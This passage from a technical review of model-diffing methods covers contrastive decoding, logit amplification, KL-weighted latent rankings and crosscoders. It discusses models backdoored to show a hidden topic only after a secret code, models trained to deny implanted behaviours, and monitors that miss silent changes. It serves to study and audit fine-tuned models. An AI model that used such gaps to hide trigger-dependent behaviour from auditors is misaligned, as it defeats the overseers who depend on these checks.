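*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) uses the same formula to recover facts from fine-tuning data. Its method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), differs from Goodfire's in three ways. It omits the chat template. It starts from an empty prompt or a single vague word such as "The" or "It", so the analyst doesn't have to guess a topic. It also excludes any token whose probability under the later model is below a tenth of the top token's, which keeps the text coherent.

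The team generated 50 texts from each of 20 fine-tuned models, covering five sets of false facts and four original models. One language model summarised the texts and another graded the summary from 1 to 5. A 4 required at least two specific facts. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, whereas ADL's mean score was 2.42. For a model with false beliefs about a drug approval, the CDD texts contained the drug's name, the committee's 12–0 vote and the claimed 37% reduction in decline.

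Amplification explains only part of this success. Without it, the vague openings scored 3.71 on the Gemma models with 1 billion parameters, compared with 4.31 for the full method. Amplification mattered much more for the Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, where it raised the score from 1.82 to 3.49.

The probability cut-off can remove the tokens needed to find small changes. A word with a probability of one in ten thousand passes only if no token has a probability above one in a thousand. Vague openings help because they leave the model unsure how to continue, but the cut-off still does some harm. On the large Qwen models, raising it to half the top token's probability reduced the scores to between 1.00 and 1.87, while removing it and doubling the amplification gave a score of 4.36. On the small Gemma models, removing it under strong amplification lowered the score to 2.78 because implausible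 tokens dominated.

Kocher and colleagues see the same conflict in amplification generally, because a token far down the distribution may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense. Diff Mining avoids this because it never generates text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* nevertheless reports substantial gains from a related method on models trained to deny their implanted behaviours. That method also works without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

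### Ranking latents by small changes

None of these methods names a latent. The most direct way to connect them to a dictionary is to add up each latent's attribution over the positions that the high-KL list leaves out:

$$A_j^{\text{low}}=\sum_{t\notin H}A_{j,t},$$

where $A_{j,t}$ is the estimated effect of latent $j$ on the KL at position $t$ and $H$ is the set of high-KL tokens. Suppose a formatting latent accounts for 1 nat at each of five tokens and a tone latent for 0.0005 nats at each of 20,000. The tone latent contributes twice as much in total, but only the formatting latent would appear in a ranking based on $H$.

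The one-point gradient, which takes little compute, should work well at low-KL tokens. Near its minimum the KL is quadratic, so multiplying the starting slope by the full distance gives twice the actual fall. If the activations also differ only slightly and account for the whole divergence, every latent's estimate is doubled and the ranking doesn't change. The saturation that distorts estimates at high-KL tokens doesn't occur. But random differences still accumulate, so the analyst should compare the result with one from two models fine-tuned on the same data in different orders.

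Diff Mining suggests a signed target, the average logit of the words from one topic, such as baking, relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The analyst estimates how much each latent raises this target. One backward pass per text gives these estimates for all positions and latents. The score is proportional to the shift rather than to its square, and each topic gets its own shortlist. However, a shift that raises "cake" in nearly every context may be almost constant, and the dictionary's bias could absorb it, so the analyst should also compute the bias's contribution.

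Amplified sampling could supply the bad completions for the OpenAI attribution method. The method's first case study used 35. Collecting that many would take about 350,000 samples if one answer in 10,000 were harmful, but about 1,050 if amplification raised the rate to one in 30. However, Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using text that the model itself sampled, and neither model would normally write the amplified answers.

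Nobody appears to have ranked diff latents in any of these three ways. The closest published work, *SAE on activation differences*, sums the KL over whole responses, so it includes the low-KL tokens, but it does this only on prompts chosen for one behaviour. Kocher and colleagues leave the use of model internals to future work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers diffing of internal representations and logit diff amplification in separate sections.

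A ranking based on amplified text could also favour the wrong latents. Amplification strengthens formatting habits along with other changes, and it boosts a phrase more when the ratio between the two models' probabilities is larger. It can therefore reverse the order of two ways of expressing the same behaviour. Suppose the probability of one phrase rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and that of another from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The later model uses the first phrase a hundred times as often, but at $\alpha=2$ the two are equally likely, and at $\alpha=3$ the second is ten times as likely. The latents behind the second phrase would then rank higher, although it hardly ever occurs in normal use.

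In CDD's results, an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 49% of the texts from the baking models but only 0.5% of the training documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect a difference in how the documents were produced, so amplification may not be the cause. For the models trained on false facts about Roman concrete, she was less common in the texts (13.5%) than in the documents (43.2%). A latent for this character could rank high or low without reflecting how common she was in the training data.

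Amplification is safer for testing a shortlist. An analyst can remove a latent from the later model, amplify with the same $\alpha$ as before, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. If the amplified rate starts at one in 30, a thousand samples would contain about 33 cases, enough to detect a large drop. At an unamplified rate of one in 10,000, the same number of samples would most likely contain none, with or without the latent.

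## Capabilities that leave next-token predictions unchanged

Amplifying logits or adding up many small divergences can reveal a change that produces a low KL. Some changes produce no KL at all on the text an analyst examines. Suppose the two models agree at every position of that text:

$$p^{\text{later}}(v\mid x_{<t})=p^{\text{earlier}}(v\mid x_{<t})\qquad\text{for every token } v \text{ and position } t.$$

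If the two models' next-token predictions are identical, every ratio in the KL formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so $\mathrm{KL}_t=0$ everywhere. The KL-weighted sum $\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\,f_j(t)$ is therefore zero for every latent. All positions tie, so there are no high-KL tokens from which to compute the enrichment ratio. The gradient scores are also zero, because the KL is at its minimum. No latent ranks above another, however much the activations differ. Amplification fails too, because it multiplies a difference of zero.

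Two trained models never agree exactly, so a program would still print a ranked list, with latents linked to meaningless differences at the top. More often, the models do diverge on the text, but for reasons unrelated to the change that matters. The list then looks normal but omits latents linked to that change.

The condition covers only the text examined. If the two distributions agreed after every possible text, both models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and no user could tell them apart. A change can therefore be silent for three different reasons:

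- **Absent trigger:** the later model behaves differently, but only in situations that the text doesn't contain.
- **Unused structure:** training has built something inside the later model that its outputs don't use yet.
- **Changed route:** the later model reaches the same predictions through a different internal computation.

### Behaviour whose trigger is absent

Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. The fine-tuning had worked, because the model made this assumption on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?". But ordinary conversations rarely triggered the behavior.

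The team took the 57 WildChat prompts that a language model had rated most likely to elicit the assumption and sampled 200 answers to each from each model. According to two judge models, both models made the assumption in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. If anything, the original model made it more often.

The team then searched 19,855 WildChat prompts and kept the 513 with the highest rating, but again found no significant difference. The behaviour did appear occasionally. For one prompt, a request for tips on staying safe in Morocco, 30% of the fine-tuned model's answers were written as if the reader were female.

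The judges add some uncertainty. One judge classed an answer containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another answer containing it as neutral. This noise could hide a small real difference, so the experiment doesn't prove that the two models' probabilities were equal on these prompts. But it shows that selecting relevant-looking prompts from ordinary conversations wasn't enough.

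A KL ranking on these prompts would still have found differences, because the fine-tuned model also gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. The description "shorter answers" applied to 83% of the test pairs and identified the right model in 97% of those. The high-KL tokens would probably include many places where one model ends its answer and the other continues, so the top latents would concern length instead of gender.

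Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built models with a deliberately hidden behaviour. Each model brings up a particular topic only when the user's message starts with the right code. For example, one version of Qwen3 8B compares language models to NBA players after "Your SEP code is 432123" (only the first three digits matter). With the code 123456, or no code, it answers normally.

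The team asked 100 such models 20 random questions each and had another language model guess the topic from the answers. For Qwen3 4B, the guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale. When the team put the trigger before every question, the guesses became about as accurate as those from the study's best method, which scored 4.76.

If the text included the trigger, words about basketball would be ordinary high-KL tokens, so KL would work well if the analyst knew what text to choose. But guessing the sentence isn't enough, because the code must also start with the right three digits. A random code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, which means 1,000 prompts with random codes have only a 63% chance of containing the trigger at least once. However, twenty sampled answers can't rule out a slight rise in words about basketball without the trigger, so measuring KL over many contexts might still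 reveal a leak.

The best method in the study, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses the model's weights to identify the change. Goel and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights using 4,660 models with known topics. When they attached the add-on to a model not used in that training, the model could answer "What topic were you trained on?" without a trigger. The weights therefore evidently contained information that ordinary answers did not reveal.

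When the team trained the add-on to report the trigger instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right for any of five models, which is no better than guessing. The add-on for topics also scored only 1.25 on versions of Qwen3 4B fine-tuned on news stories, compared with 1.00 for asking the model. An analyst would need examples of the kind of change they were looking for before starting the search.

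### Structure that forms before the outputs use it

Grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly, is an early example of unused structure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

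By the end of training, the network was using a general algorithm. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at five key frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer $c$ by a sum of terms

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which are all at their largest when $c$ is correct. To find out when this algorithm formed, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's loss with everything except the key frequencies removed, and again with only the key frequencies removed. Both measures moved steadily before the accuracy jumped. The sudden improvement came later, while weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was removing the memorised answers.

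Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar delay in generative models trained on synthetic data. Interventions on a model's internal representations could make it manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts could. They hypothesize that this happens in generative models more generally.

In grokking, the network sees the same examples thousands of times. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used each example at most once, so memorisation can't explain their results. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding paths through graphs. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped quickly.

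During the flat stretch, the team could already read from the activations intermediate results such as the carry bits in an addition. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, and compared them with probes on a network with random weights. They call these intermediate results quiet features because they don't show up in the loss.

The team then removed some of these features from models that had learned the task. The table gives the resulting loss for addition.

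| Numbers added | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after a random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Carry | 0.0000000008 | 0.031 | 0.0000000008 |
| 16-bit | Bit of the first number | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000009 |
| 32-bit | Carry | 0.0000000001 | 0.030 | 0.0000000002 |
| 32-bit | Bit of the first number | 0.0000000001 | 0.789 | 0.000035 |

A readable feature can be useless, as the bit of the first number was in 16-bit addition, but the carry clearly matters to the finished model. However, losses this low occur only after the sudden drop, so the experiment doesn't show what the carry did during the flat stretch. Many quiet features also disappeared after the drop. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the model may have switched to other representations, but they didn't investigate this.

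The closest evidence for language models comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, who studied pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. A language model's last step multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a matrix, the readout, which has one row $w_v$ for each vocabulary token. The logit of token $v$ is $h\cdot w_v$, so between two checkpoints it changes by

$$h^{\text{later}}\cdot w_v^{\text{later}}-h^{\text{earlier}}\cdot w_v^{\text{earlier}}.$$

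A token's logit can change because the hidden state changes, the readout matrix changes, or both. The predictions stay the same if every token's logit changes by the same amount. So a hidden state can gain information without affecting the choice between "is" and "are" if the new information is added in a direction orthogonal to the difference between the readout rows for those two tokens.

The team tested this on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At training step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a probe on the hidden state classified the subject as singular or plural with almost no errors, while the model's accuracy in choosing between the two verb forms was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone also stayed near chance, so the tokens alone did not explain the hidden-state probe's accuracy.

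To test whether a slow-developing readout explained the gap, He and colleagues also decoded the step-512 hidden states with readouts from other checkpoints. None of the readouts from intermediate checkpoints did better than chance. For subject number, then, the hidden states had to change before any of these readouts could use the information.

For general next-token prediction, the readout did lag behind the hidden states. In Pythia 1B, applying the step-1,000 readout to earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and by 0.15 nats at step 512. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the readout also sooner closed the gap between what a probe could read and what the model predicted, although the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

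These gaps were largest early in training. The readout of the Pythia models reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, and Ge and colleagues saw most latents begin to form around step 1,000. The subject-number test also involved only a choice between two verb forms, so it is weak evidence about when a complex skill exists inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

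These results concern accuracy, loss or one choice between two words, which can all stay flat while other predictions change, so none of them amounts to a KL of zero. Around step 512, many of Pythia's predictions are changing at once, so a KL ranking of two nearby checkpoints would assign credit for word frequencies and common phrases, but the latent for subject number would get none for the verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another example, in which Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns reflecting syntax formed before accuracy improved on a grammar benchmark. Loss dropped sharply while these patterns formed, so the outputs were changing too.

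### The same predictions by a different route

The grokking network also came to produce the same answers by a different method. Its accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% early and stayed there, first because it had memorised the answers and later because it calculated them. In the finished network, removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. An analyst who compared only the top answers on training pairs would miss the change in method.

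Two networks can also learn different methods from the start. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes Zhong and colleagues' finding that transformers learn modular addition with one of two algorithms: "Clock", which resembles reading a clock, or the less familiar "Pizza". If a Clock network and a Pizza network are both almost certain of every correct answer, the KL between them is close to zero. But the networks were trained separately, so the finding doesn't show that a model switches from one algorithm to the other.

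Language-model checkpoints give weaker evidence. Bayazit and colleagues compared middle-layer activations across the pretraining of OLMo 1B. Accuracy on verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion. BLOOM showed the same pattern between 55 and 341 billion tokens. The models were presumably still learning other things, so the activations may have changed for reasons unrelated to grammar.

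*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that the geometry of the activations in OLMo 2 and Pythia goes through distinct phases while the loss falls almost steadily. Internal changes can therefore be uneven even when an output measure changes smoothly. But the models' predictions also change as the loss falls, so this result doesn't isolate a change in how a model computes the same predictions.

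Two models can make the same prediction from different activations. Suppose the earlier model represents "plural" as +1 along some direction, and its later layers multiply this by 2.2 to get the logit of "are" relative to "is". Its probability of "are" is then 0.9. If the later model represents "plural" as −1 and multiplies by −2.2, the probability is still 0.9, so the KL is zero even though the activation has moved by 2.

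| Score | Value for the "plural" latent |
|---|---|
| KL-weighted activity | 0 |
| One-point gradient of the KL | 0 |
| Relative norm difference | 0.5 (equal lengths) |
| Cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors | −1 |
| KL after patching the earlier activation into the later model | 1.76 nats |

The last row is the hybrid from the patching test. It combines the earlier model's +1 with the later model's −2.2, so the probability of "are" falls to 0.1. If the original models agree at a position but the hybrid has a large KL there, this suggests that the activations changed and the later layers changed to match.

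Integrated gradients would also give this latent a score, because they measure the slope along the whole path from +1 to −1. Moving the earlier model's activation along this path raises the KL from 0 to 1.76, so the latent would score +1.76. A latent that explains a divergence gets a negative score, so sorting from the most negative would put this one last. An analyst interested in changed routes should therefore sort by absolute value.

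This difference may not matter. If the later layers compensate for it exactly on every input, the two models behave identically, and the analyst has found only a different way of representing the same information. The difference matters if the models give the same answers on the text examined but different ones elsewhere. For example, a model that has memorised sums and one that calculates them can agree on the sums in that text but disagree on new ones.

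### Which remedies reach which changes

Several methods find changes without relying on a divergence in the text examined. Each works for some silent changes and fails for others.

| Method | Absent trigger | Unused structure | Changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences on unrelated text | If training left a trace in that text | If the structure is active there | Shows a change, but not what it means |
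| Decoder norms | If the dictionary's training text contained the trigger | Yes, if the dictionary learned it | If a latent's length changed |
| Targeted prompts | If the analyst can guess the trigger | No | No |
| Steering | If the dictionary has the latent | If later layers respond to it | No |
| Removing the latent from each model | No, because it is inactive | No | Yes |

### Activation differences on unrelated text

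On narrowly fine-tuned models, the most successful of these methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the averaging method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The paper used Patchscope to interpret the average difference on unrelated web text. Patchscope inserts this vector into a short prompt and reads off the tokens the model then predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. The paper also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

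An agent running on GPT-5 received both sets of results and had to describe what the fine-tuning had changed in each of 33 models. A control agent could only chat with the two versions of each model. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both versions | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
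|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with no prompts than the control did with 50. It did about as well when the comparison was with the base model instead of the chat model, even though that difference included all the chat training. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore show up in the activations even when 50 prompts don't reveal it.

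Fine-tuning still changed some models' predictions on the web text. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's, which lowered the loss on web text for a Qwen model and a Llama model. Kocher and colleagues also found that a baking model had a raised logit for "cake" in nearly every web context they tried. ADL therefore detects a change that is hard to see in the outputs, which is a weaker result than detecting one that leaves the outputs the same.

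The trace also depends on unusually uniform training data. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 web texts was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so the trace disappeared partly because fine-tuning had changed the model less. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

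None of the 33 models has a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger. Goel and colleagues' models would be a useful test because each learned to answer normally without the trigger. If this training left the activations on ordinary text almost unchanged, the average activation difference would not reveal the behaviour.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activation differences as an early warning of misalignment in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, and found a direction for each in the original model. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They then used a regression trained on earlier runs to predict the share of misaligned answers from these measurements.

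In 20 of 24 dangerous runs on new datasets, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where measured misalignment passed 6%. Some misaligned answers may already have appeared by then, so this doesn't show that the activations changed before the behaviour did. Harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations a long way. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. All seven measurements together could distinguish such runs, but only for traits that Nghiem and colleagues had chosen in advance.

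An analyst with a crosscoder could use activation differences to rank latents without any outputs:

$$C_j=\frac1T\sum_t f_j(t)\,\big\|d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}\big\|.$$

This score is each latent's average contribution to the difference the dictionary describes. In the "plural" example, with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, the latent scores 2 wherever it fires, even though its KL is zero and its norms are equal. But a latent whose trigger is absent still scores zero. The score also omits any shift that the dictionary's biases absorb, which is a serious gap for the nearly constant shifts that ADL detects.

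### Norms and weight differences

The norm ranking doesn't depend on changes in the outputs, so it can find structure that has formed in the later model but isn't used yet. Comparing only two checkpoints can still miss a feature that forms and disappears between them without affecting the outputs, because it has no long decoder vector in either checkpoint. Finding such a feature requires a crosscoder trained on snapshots in between.

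When the trigger is absent, norms help only if the dictionary's own training text contained it. A dictionary trained on ordinary conversations has never processed "Your SEP code is 432", so it probably has no latent for the code. It is more likely to have a latent for the topic, basketball, because ordinary text mentions it. But the original model presumably represents basketball too, so the latent could have similar norms in both models and rank in the middle.

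Norms also can't distinguish a dangerous skill that appears only with the right prompt from a difference that never affects any answer. On text where KL is zero, the outputs can't distinguish them either.

Comparing the models' weights requires no choice of text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes the matrix of weight changes from fine-tuning and keeps only its dominant direction, which isolates the implanted behaviour if the change is concentrated there. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny 14 implanted behaviours, this worked much better than earlier methods for models that had learned from synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline for models that had learned from example conversations.

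### Prompts, steering and removal

When the data contains no text that triggers a capability, the simplest fix is to write prompts that do. The wedding question immediately revealed the gender assumption, and a KL ranking computed on similar questions would include relevant token positions. But the researchers already knew what to ask about. An analyst who doesn't know could start with the latents that score zero in the KL ranking, read the text that most activates those with a high relative norm difference, and write prompts on the same subjects. Repeating the KL ranking on these prompts would show which of the latents affect predictions there.

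Steering adds the latent's direction to the model's activations, so the analyst doesn't have to find an input that triggers it. It needs a control, because adding a basketball latent to the original model would probably make it talk about basketball too. The analyst should steer both models with equal strength and compare their answers. Even then, steering doesn't show what would activate the latent in normal use.

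Steering can also fail to reveal structure that the later layers don't use yet. At training step 512, none of the intermediate readouts that He et al. tried could turn Pythia's information about subject number into the right verb. Strengthening that information in the final hidden state would probably not change the choice between "is" and "are". A probe can find the information, but someone first has to think of looking for subject number and label examples.

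Researchers could use Goel and colleagues' models to test these remedies when the trigger is absent, because each model's topic and code are known. For each of a few models, they could train one crosscoder on ordinary conversations and another on text that includes the codes, then look for the topic's latent by KL, norms and steering. If only the second crosscoder contained a working latent, the main obstacle would be the crosscoder's training text. If both did, the first would show that steering can expose a behaviour even if the analyst never finds its trigger.

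To detect a changed route to the same prediction, the analyst can remove a latent from each model separately and compare the effects. If both models give "are" a probability of 0.9, but removing the latent lowers it to 0.5 in only one of them, then only that model relies on the latent for this prediction. The Relative Indirect Effect of Bayazit and colleagues estimates this difference using the gradient of each model's own preference between two words. That gradient can be nonzero even where the KL divergence between the models is zero.
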